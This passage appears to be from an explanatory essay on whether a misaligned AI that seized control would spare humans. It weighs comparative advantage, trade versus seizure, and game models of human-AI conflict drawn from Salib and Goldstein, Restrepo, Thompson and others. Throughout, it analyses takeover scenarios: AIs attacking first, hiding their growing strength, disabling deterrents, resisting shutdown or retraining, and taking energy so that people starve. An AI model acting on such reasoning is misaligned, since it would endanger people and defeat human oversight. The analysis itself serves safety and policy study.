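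Whether that is a small loss depends on how the AI cares about people. One reader of Redwood Research's version of the essay imagined an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose this AI as many points as eight million stars would gain it, so it would never kill them for the solar system alone. The reader thought it would also slow its expansion to spare them. But if a billion galaxies are within reach, each with a hundred billion stars, a delay of only about four hours would lose it eight million stars.

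Greenblatt imagines an AI with a different kind of concern, one that would set aside a billionth of whatever it had, however much that was. He argues that people often behave like this, and that even those who want to do the most good in total would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics reply that this is a human habit that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Neither side has much evidence. Sparing Earth would take little of the AI's resources, but that helps people only if the AI reserves a fraction of what it has for them, as Greenblatt expects, or cares about them far more than the AI with the points does.

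Even an AI that measured its losses as shares of the total might refuse to wait. Greenblatt mentions that an impatient AI would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. If an AI valued each year 5% less than the year before, it would lose about 0.4% of the total value by waiting a month, hundreds of millions of times more than its loss from the missing galaxies. He adds that an AI this impatient would have less to gain from taking over and more reason to accept a deal.

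Competition is a more serious problem. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month. If one AI stops expanding for a month to protect people, its industry will be half the size of its rival's and it may lose everything, though each would lose almost nothing if both stopped together. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, since a few days' lead can decide who gets the resources even if it doesn't increase the total.

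An AI that cared slightly about humans might also choose an option that used fewer resources than sparing the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause for perhaps less than a month while it moved people into them, and then ruin the planet outside. Digital copies of people might take only a trillionth of its resources. Either option would keep humanity alive in some sense without leaving people alone.

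### What are the odds?

In 2023 Christiano put the chance that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill billions of people at about 50%. In the same discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that such a takeover would cause human extinction at about one in three, and he later lowered his estimates.

In September 2025, in the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the chance of extinction at about 25% and expected about half of all people to die on average. He thought an AI was 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that a small motive had a 20% chance of not being enough. That left a chance of about 70% that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. After some adjustments, he put the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. The other 10% or so came from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively wanted people dead.

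He became a little more pessimistic in the comments. He put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people at 35%. He thought it 75% likely that trade with others would give it enough incentive, provided that it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome, so his optimism depends more on unknown trading partners than on kindness. He also raised the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to 35%. The reader who proposed the points put the chance that an AI would have any motive to spare people at no more than 10% to 15%, and the chance of a motive that came from its training at only 1%.

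Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort", and these figures are best read as what each person finds plausible. They do suggest that slight concern for people would help mainly once an AI is secure. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that such concern would probably let people survive comfortably but without power, and that the risk of extinction comes mostly from the period before AIs are secure. Greenblatt similarly expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, even if industrial growth did not cause extinction. An AI still fighting for control may gain a great deal by killing people, and caring enough to give them a billionth of its resources would not stop it.

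## Does comparative advantage give an AI a reason to keep humans alive?

Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but not to leave them their land and energy if it can take both. An AI that controlled those resources would gain by supporting people only if their work was worth more to it than the resources they consumed. This could be true while computer chips are scarcer than energy, but it becomes less likely as machines get cheaper to build and run.

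### Hamburgers and cat videos

In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The reason is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a producer gives up by using a resource. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partner.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on LessWrong, applies the principle to a person and an AI who can both turn energy into hamburgers or cat videos. (A real hamburger contains about a million joules, so the figures are only illustrative.)

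| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Opportunity cost of a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 hamburger |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 hamburgers |

Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI gets a video for 10 joules, the energy it uses to make two hamburgers, instead of 20. Any price between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off than they would be without the trade.

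But the AI could instead take the person's 10,000 joules and make 500 videos. The trade saved it 10 joules, so seizure is worth a thousand times as much. Ricardo's principle implies that trade is better than no trade, but it can't show that trade is better than seizure, because it rests on the assumption that each party keeps its own resources.

In the post's example, a person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasts only one day. According to the post, the AI would try to take the person's energy even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. That figure leaves out the trade the AI would lose by attacking. The person's energy for the day is a million joules and the day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than one in 1,000.

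Those odds are still poor, and the AI accepts them because it has so little to lose. If it also lost a million joules of its own in a failed attack, it would need a slightly better than even chance of success. The decision in this example depends heavily on the risk of losing what the AI already has and hardly at all on the gains from trade.

### What the principle takes for granted

Four assumptions decide whether the principle protects anyone:

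- Both parties go on existing. Ricardo compared countries whose workers were there whether or not they traded. His principle shows who should do which job, but it doesn't show that the pay will feed them.
- Property is secure. Either party can refuse a deal and live on what it has.
- Dealing with each other is cheap. The AI saves 10 joules by buying a video, so if ordering and checking it took 11 joules, the AI would make its own.
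- The weaker party's output covers its upkeep.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to a blogger who thinks people will keep their jobs, gives practical reasons to doubt the third assumption. An AI could often finish a job faster than it could explain it to a person. Many jobs also use valuable materials that a less capable worker might waste. Few people would give a delivery van to a human driver if AIs drove much more safely, however little the human charged.

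The fourth assumption is the most important for survival. In the example, the AI will never pay more than 20 joules' worth of hamburgers for a video, because it could make one itself for that. The person can accept such low pay only because the 10,000 joules were theirs to begin with. If the AI owned all the energy and had to supply the person, each video would cost it 10,000 joules instead of 20. An AI in that position gains by supporting a worker only if

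c > u

where c is what the AI would spend to do the worker's job itself and u is what the worker needs to stay alive and working.

Even if c is larger than u, the AI need not pay the worker fairly. It might enslave people and give them just enough to live on. Comparative advantage would still determine which jobs they did.

### Horses and Native American land

Yudkowsky uses two historical cases to show how little comparative advantage guarantees. The first is the decline of working horses after the motor car arrived. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, their number in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

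According to the economist and blogger Noah Smith, the main problem with keeping horses was that they needed stables on city land and people's time to look after them, and both had become more valuable for other purposes. Feed mattered less because calories were getting cheaper.

Horses never traded with anyone. People owned them and decided how many to breed. Unlike horses, people can turn down work, learn another job, buy shares and vote for pensions, and they own the AI systems that might replace them. But these advantages depend on laws that an AI might become able to ignore. Horses did not die out, because many people enjoy riding them. That is a reason to hope that an AI would like having people around, though it has nothing to do with trade.

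The second case is the European seizure of land in the Americas. Native Americans owned land, made bargains and could fight. Europeans traded with them for furs over many generations, and both sides gained. Settlers took the land anyway, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that the people's labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. This is a better test than the horses because it shows that property rights can fail even between parties who trade with each other.

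The comparison is still imperfect. Disease killed a large share of the Native population, often before settlers wanted the land, so not all the deaths resulted from a choice between trade and conquest. Europeans also did not act as a single decision-maker. Fur traders gained from peace, while farmers gained from taking land and did not have to consider the traders' losses. A single AI would weigh the gain from taking resources against the lost trade, which would make it more cautious, but only to the extent that it valued the trade.

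Rich countries today seldom invade their trading partners, even weak ones. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* says this is partly because most of a modern country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage and then need time to rebuild and control. Governments also have to persuade their own citizens to support an invasion, and no country is hundreds of times better than another at everything. People are therefore safer from seizure if an AI mainly wants their knowledge and labour than if it mainly wants their land and power stations. In the second case, their position is more like that of the Native Americans, whose land was taken by colonists.

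### Would people trade with ants?

A common argument against expecting AI to trade with humans is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that this is mainly because we can't talk to them. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or finding leaks inside walls.

She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a dead animal, such a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Both sides could gain from a trade, but nobody can explain the job to the ants or get them to keep to an agreement, whereas an AI could do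 both with people.

Grace's argument also corrects the hamburger example, in which all the person has is energy that the AI can take. If we killed the ants, we would get some dirt and a few crumbs, but not the cleaning they could do for us. Trade can create value that seizure would destroy, and that value might be large if people could do something an AI found difficult.

She concedes that the comparison may overstate how useful humans would be to an advanced AI. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas an advanced AI might eventually do everything that humans can. Communication may not be enough for trade either. People communicate fairly well with dogs, but they own dogs instead of trading with them, and over thousands of years they bred wolves into animals that suited them better.

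In his reply to Grace, Yudkowsky listed four conditions for trade with ants. We would have to be able to communicate with them with little effort, and they would have to keep their bargains and be able to do useful work reliably. We would also have to be unable to make something that did the work with fewer resources, including a redesigned ant that ate less and accepted a smaller share of the gains. He thinks trade between people and a superintelligence will fail the last condition, because some machine could do anything a person does using fewer resources.

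Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage takes the trading partners as given, so it cannot rule out that an AI might replace people with better partners even while their work was still worth having. The AI could build robots, or alter humans to be more obedient and cheaper to keep. But it would need to create these replacements before it could do without the people, and a small improvement might not justify the expense of creating them and fighting a war.

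### Computing power and energy

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) makes the best-known case that people could keep well-paid work even if AI someday does every task better than any human. He compares AI to an investor who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

Many readers thought Smith was promising jobs for everyone. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he explained that he had meant only that people could keep their jobs if something limited the amount of AI without limiting people. Computing power might do this, because human brains and muscles don't run on computer chips.

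In Smith's example, an AI using one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is not much. The human therefore keeps the job, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it.

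In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply similar reasoning to an AI that does not share human goals. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs can both profit from peace. They say the proposal fails if human labour becomes worthless, because an AI would then do best to seize what people have. AIs might still buy land or materials, but that trade would end once people had sold them.

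Salib and Goldstein give several reasons why human labour might keep its value. They say people may stay better at some jobs for a surprisingly long time, because human hands are good at delicate work and some skills are hard to learn from data, but they expect this advantage to run out eventually. They also suggest that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain things, though they call this speculative.

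Comparative advantage could give an AI a reason to keep humans alive. In one thought experiment, an AI wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at every task this involves. It can copy itself to get more done at once, but each copy needs a chip to run on. If it uses its chips to steer repair robots around its data centre, it finds fewer primes. It would find more by hiring people for the repairs and paying them with something that takes little computing to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

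Whether comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to keep humans alive depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it has a reason to hire people, who don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are using up the resource it lacks. Salib and Goldstein assume the AI can do the same work with less energy than people, so they expect it to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They therefore conclude that trade will last only if the AI is short of something that human workers use little of and always has a better use for more of it.

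Both conditions could hold for some time, since chips are extremely hard to make. Smith argues that energy is not the main obstacle, citing Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But chips are made of ordinary materials, and an AI with enough factories and robots could turn more energy into more chips. Smith accepts that it might then make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He expects governments to prevent this, and in the repost he favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. That policy is sensible, but it only works if governments can enforce it against whoever owns the data centres.

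### When would wages cover the cost of living?

A person can have a comparative advantage and still starve. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that we can't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the profits from comparative advantage alone. We need a model of the whole economy for that.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, presents a model in which AI can do every job, given enough computing power. Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that this model could be read as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work or that work becomes ever more expensive, but it can grow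 without more supplementary work.

As computing power grows, AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. Restrepo explains that if AI left an essential task to a fixed number of people, that task would hold back everything else. This is compatible with Ricardo's principle, because his own example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A very large partner can make both goods, and its costs then set the price.

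In the long run, someone who competes with AI earns

W = A × C

where C is the computing power it would take to replace them in the job that is hardest to replace them in, and A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. The wage stays above zero because each worker frees some computing power for other uses. But A and C both settle at fixed values, so wages stop rising while the economy goes on growing.

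Restrepo's model contradicts part of Smith's case. Smith argues that the opportunity cost of AI will rise without limit as society gets richer, and that human pay could rise with it. In the model, the price of computing power levels off at A, and no wage can exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's suggestion that much human work will never be important enough to automate. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in his model people keep these jobs when workers are so plentiful that their wages are lower than the cost of automation.

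In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, meaning AI that can do all valuable work, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good living, and Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they would be without AGI. However, his workers don't need land or energy to stay alive, so we can't use the model to work out whether their wages would cover the cost of living.

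Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ computer operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ on 700 watts, so matching one brain would take 7 to 700 kilowatts. The world uses about 2.5 kilowatts per person for all purposes. By these rough figures, a person still needs less energy than the chips required to match a brain, and chips would have to become 3 to 280 times more efficient to change that.

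I would not rely on this for long. Few jobs require a machine to imitate a whole brain, and an AI can already draft a page of text with far less energy than a person uses while writing one. The relevant C is the one for the job in which a person is hardest to replace. Nobody knows how large it will be, but better software and chips can reduce the energy that job takes.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, are less hopeful about wages and call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also object that he treats labour and computing power as the only inputs, since rare minerals, energy or space might run short even if computing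 power were plentiful.

A simple example shows why a third input matters so much. Suppose machines can replace workers one for one and both need land and energy, whose supply is fixed:

Y = (L + K)^0.7 × T^0.3

Here Y is output, L the number of workers, K the number of machines that do the same work, and T the land and energy. Each time the total workforce, human and machine, grows tenfold, the wage falls by half and the rent on land and energy rises fivefold, so a day's wage buys a tenth as much of them. A worker who earned ten times what they needed for food, heat and somewhere to live would earn just enough after one tenfold increase, and would starve after a second without some other income.

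Workers also fare badly in two other models, though the papers don't stress this condition. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), wages fall to zero as the stock of AI grows without limit. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages rise while AI makes workers more productive, then stagnate or collapse once it replaces them. But if workers and machines are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, adding machines can't lower the wage. At worst, when a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, the wage stays the same. For it to fall towards zero, something else has to be scarce, or the technology has to change so that each worker is less useful.

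Salib and Goldstein mention an opposing effect. As machines make most goods cheap, people may spend a growing share of their money on whatever still requires human work. Farming and manufacturing, for example, shrank as a share of the American economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. This shift in spending would support wages as long as some valuable work still needed people. It would give much less support if machines could do everything, which is the case comparative advantage was supposed to cover.

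People who own land or power stations do not have to live on wages. In the example with fixed land, their rents rise fivefold each time the workforce grows tenfold, so they could become very rich while their labour lost its value. But the higher the rent, the more an AI would save by taking the land instead of paying for it.

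## When does continued trade pay better than attack?

An AI gains more from continued trade than from attack if two conditions hold. First, its yearly gains from trade, as a share of the value of what it could seize, must exceed the yearly rate at which it discounts the future. Second, it must be unable to earn as much from the seized resources without people. Even then, it might attack if it expected people to attack first. People have a similar reason to strike early if they expect the AI to become much stronger.

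### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, start with a game between humans and a misaligned AI. Each side chooses once between attacking the other and leaving it alone. A human attack could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack is anything the AI does that stops people from pursuing their goals. Either side, if it attacked, would try to make the result permanent, because a partly defeated opponent could recover and strike back.

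| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace produces the highest total, 6,000, or 3,000 for each side. But if humans hold back, the AI can get 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. The same is true for humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

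Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes the conflict worse because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and courts and police would support the company. The company would keep the benefit, but everyone would share the risk that the AI fought back. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects its owner to shut it down.

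The order of the payoffs matters in this first game, not their exact values. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were below 3,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it doesn't show that humans and AIs will face these payoffs.

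### Why a right to survive may not be enough

One possible remedy is to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted. People could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them less harshly. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would get them 3,000.

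This works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from such a right, so they would always be tempted to revoke the right.

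A treaty in which both sides promised never to attack would have a different weakness, because an attack that broke it might leave no court to enforce it and no one left to bring a case.

### Trade in small pieces

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and if either side failed to deliver, a court could make it pay. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the same basic rights as corporations to own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. They take no firm position on votes for AIs, and they oppose giving AIs rights to improve or copy themselves freely or to keep their activities wholly private.

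In the second version of the game, each completed deal gives each side 3. If they make no deal, each keeps what it has, worth 1. They can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a one-sided attack.

But this calculation would favor peace over attack even without trade. If the two sides never traded and kept what they had, each would also have 5,001 after 5,001 rounds. Peace does better in this model mainly because the rounds never end and a gain in the distant future counts as much as a gain today.

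Peace also depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. In a known final round, attacking a peaceful partner would yield 5,000 and trading would yield 3, so both would attack. Expecting that, each would do better to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. If an AI could predict when it would stop needing people, peace might break down long before then.

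### How patient would the AI have to be?

Someone who discounts the future values a gain less the longer they have to wait for it. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their calculation and say that including it would, in general, simply require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round's gain is worth a fraction d less than the gain from the round before, endless trade is worth

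3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006, or 0.06% a round. At 1% a round, even endless trade is worth only 300.

What this means in years depends on how often the two sides trade:

| Time between deals | Highest yearly discount at which trade wins | Value of endless trade at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One day | About 20% | About 21,000 |
| One week | About 3% | About 3,000 |
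| One month | About 0.7% | About 700 |

Daily trade does so much better than monthly trade because each deal is the same size, so daily deals add up to about 30 times as much trade. A year of daily deals is worth 1,095, or 22% of the 5,000 that an attack would bring, while a year of monthly deals is worth 36, or 0.7%. The decision resembles an owner's choice between renting out a house and selling it, in which a high sale price or impatience makes selling more attractive.

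The discount must also include the risk that trade ends for other reasons. Software companies routinely replace old products, so an AI might expect its owner to shut it down within a year. It would then have little future trade to lose, even if it cared about the distant future.

Legal rights might therefore do more good by making the AI secure than by making each deal more profitable. In the model, contracts raise the gain per round from 1 to 3. This triples the highest discount at which peace is better for the AI than attack, from 0.02% to 0.06%. Protection from deletion could lower the AI's actual discount by much more, if the AI believed the protection would last.

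### What the winner earns afterwards

The fixed payoff of 5,000 is harder to defend. In the model, trade produces income forever, whereas the winner of a war gets a single sum. But a victorious AI would own land, power stations and factories, which could produce income for as long as it kept them running.

Suppose the AI gets 5,000 at once and then earns w in every round after its victory. An attack is worth 5,000 + w/d, so trade pays better only if

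3 − w > 5,000 × d

If w is 2, the highest discount rate at which trade is better than attack falls from 0.06% a round to 0.02%, or about 7% a year with daily deals. If w is 3 or more, attack is always better, however patient the AI is. In that case, patience makes attack more attractive, because a patient AI cares more about the extra income it would have after winning.

An AI that still needed human workers might earn almost nothing after a war, which would make w very small. But if its machines could do the same work, it might earn more than it did in peacetime, because it would no longer have to pay people for their land and energy. The case for peace through trade therefore depends more on how well an AI could replace people than on how patient it is.

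### Would a far stronger AI tax people instead?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI much stronger than any government might not take everything. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc that people own, perhaps to make paperclips. He then removes people's protections from the scenario one at a time.

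At first, governments can still punish theft. The AI buys the zinc as long as people would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it. If governments are too weak to punish theft but there are rival AIs, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The threat of losing that production gives the first AI a reason to take only part of what people make.

If there is one dominant AI and no escape, Thompson expects it to tax people. Here he draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory gains from its prosperity. People who have lost everything will produce less next year, and the ruler will have less to take. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it could get every year by taxing. The AI chooses to tax if

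δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value it places today on one unit of next year's income. Suppose it could take 100 now and 20 a year afterwards, or collect 50 every year. It would tax if δ were at least 0.625, so even an AI that valued next year's income at less than two-thirds of this year's would hold back.

Salib and Goldstein's game requires much more patience, with δ above 0.9994 per round, because an attack there is worth 1,667 rounds of trade. In this example the AI can seize only as much as two years of tax would bring.

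But Thompson assumes that taking everything leaves the AI with less income in later years than taxing would. If robots could work the mines and bring in 60 a year, the AI would earn more by seizing the mines, in the first year and every year after, so even a very patient AI would have no reason to tax. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to argue that people's output would stay valuable, so his argument has the same limits.

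Thompson adapts his last case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In it, the AI gets only one chance to take what people have. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery and can't do better by leaving people alone.

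Although nobody can steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet, an AI strong enough to take the zinc could presumably also take the mine or force people to work in it. Thompson says that people's position gets worse in each successive case, but by his payoffs they do better when the AI pays in advance than when it taxes them. This is because he assumes people can refuse to produce more than they need, even when they face an AI that no government could resist.

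He accepts that a dominant AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still have reason to feed, educate and care for them if that made them more productive. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect such an AI to avoid waste and pointless cruelty, but not to leave people free.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish or escape the AI and the AI is impatient. He expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. These conditions leave out self-sufficiency, which he considers only briefly. He suggests that an AI that didn't need people would have little reason to steal from them, and that people might be able to pay it to limit any harm it did by accident. But an AI that has no use for human labour may still want the land people live on, and people can't pay it with something it could take anyway.

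### Fear of being attacked first

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains a second equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's game, because neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade, and the same is true for humans if they expect the AI to attack. Each side may therefore prefer trade but still attack because it doesn't trust the other.

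How much trust they need depends on how valuable trade is. Let V be the total value of trade and p the chance that the other side is about to attack. Trading is the better choice only if

(1 − p) × (V − 5,000) > 1,000 × p

After 1,667 rounds, trade is worth V = 5,001, and it pays better than attack only if the chance of an attack is below 0.1%. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, that chance can be as high as 50%, and if trade is worth 10,000, as high as 83%. So 1,667 rounds make trade slightly better than attack but are far too few for two sides that distrust each other. A few hundred more rounds would make a large difference.

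Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build trust by granting AIs rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Paying a weak AI for work that people could have forced it to do would be expensive, so it would be better evidence than a mere promise that people meant to keep the peace.

The signal would still be imperfect, because people can change their laws. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override AI rights after a frightening attack, and they use this to reassure readers that granting rights early isn't dangerous. But an AI would have reason to worry that people might also override its rights after a false alarm.

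The game also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AIs as one player by noting that many copies of one AI, all with the same goal, might act together. Humans are less likely to do so. One government or company could attack while everyone else was still trading, and an AI might respond before finding out how many people supported the attack.

### How much could people bargain for?

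War wastes resources, so there should usually be some peaceful division that both sides prefer. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over, so each can expect to get 40% by fighting. Both do better under any settlement that gives each more than 40%, and humans could demand almost 60%.

The terms get much worse if the AI is stronger. If it has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the resources, it expects 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, from fighting. Humans expect about 5%, and the most they could hold out for is about 6%:

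| AI's chance of winning | Resources lost in a war | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | Most humans could hold out for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 1% | 94% | 5% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 4% | 24% |

Six per cent might still be enough to live on, especially if AI had made the world much richer. The last row shows that people could get better terms by making victory more damaging to the AI, even if their own chance of winning stayed the same. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were losing. Losing those chips might hurt an AI badly but people much less. An unreliable off switch would also help, by lowering the AI's chance of winning.

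Such a system might go off by accident, and an AI that knew about it would have a reason to disable it or stockpile chips before attacking. The system would probably deter best if the AI couldn't find every part of it, but secrecy would make it harder for people to check that it was safe.

### When the balance of power is shifting

A settlement that suits both sides today may not last if one of them is getting stronger. This is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it later. James Fearon and Robert Powell, political scientists whose work Salib and Goldstein draw on, used it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

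Suppose the resources in dispute produce 100 units a year. This year, each side would have an even chance of winning a war, and the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. From next year, the AI would have a 95% chance of winning, and a war would destroy only 1%. People and the AI can each expect 40 units a year from fighting now, so both would do better under a deal that gave people 45 units every year and the AI 55. But next year the AI could expect 94 units a year from war, and would then have no reason to give people more than about 6.

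The AI might try to make up for this by giving people all 100 units this year. Over three years, people would then get about 112 units by waiting, compared with an expected 120 from an immediate war. Over 11 years, the figures would be about 160 and 440. So people who looked only at their share of the resources would attack now, although both sides would prefer a peaceful deal they could trust.

An AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first or to hide how fast it was improving. This is partly why Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs full privacy. If people can't tell how strong an AI is, they may either demand too much or attack because they overestimate the danger.

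They also argue that trade avoids this trap by making both sides richer, which could be true if it made them rich enough. In the example, people would have no reason to attack if the yearly total grew to about 670 units, because their 6% share would then match what they could expect from war. This assumes that they couldn't get the same growth after winning, perhaps by building a safer AI. Trade would also take time to multiply output nearly sevenfold, and the AI might gain its military advantage sooner.

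### Which AIs could the proposal restrain?

Salib and Goldstein limit their case for AI rights to moderately powerful AIs, which could do people great harm but would run a real risk by attacking. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. An AI strong enough to win with almost no losses, or one with nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to keep trading peacefully with people. If the first AI that people consider giving rights to is that powerful, Salib and Goldstein think people would die whether or not they granted the rights.

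They think an AI could become extremely capable before it gained more from attack than from trade. It would have to be almost certain of winning, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy what it wanted. But the bargaining example shows that people's position would weaken long before then. An AI with a 95% chance of winning would still have something to lose by attacking, yet it could insist on keeping 94% of the resources.

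The rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become overwhelmingly powerful, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to keep records of how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. An AI with property and contracts would at least have something to lose, unlike an AI waiting for its owner to delete it.

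These duties would work only while people could detect violations and collect the fines. An AI almost strong enough to overpower humanity might decide that breaking the rules was worth the risk, especially if it needed to break them only once.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights can't make conflict more likely, because without rights it is practically certain. At worst, they say, rights would delay a war and leave people facing a stronger opponent. But they derive this near-certainty from the payoffs in their first table. If people could have kept an AI under control without giving it rights, letting it build up wealth might create a new danger.

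### What human conflicts suggest

Much of the research on human conflict suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who studied relations between states from 1885 to 1992 and found that countries with closer economic ties were less likely to fight. In a 1999 review, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

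A two-to-one majority leaves plenty of disagreement, and counting studies doesn't show which ones are reliable. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries that expect peace are more willing to trade with each other.

The economist Saumitra Jha found that Indian towns with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence in modern times. He attributes this to medieval ports where Muslim merchants had advantages in overseas shipping that Hindus could not easily copy, so each group had something the other needed. The tolerance lasted centuries longer than those advantages, which suggests that trade can create habits and institutions that outlast the original dependence. That is encouraging, but both groups were human, they went on living side by side, and neither had overwhelming power over the other.

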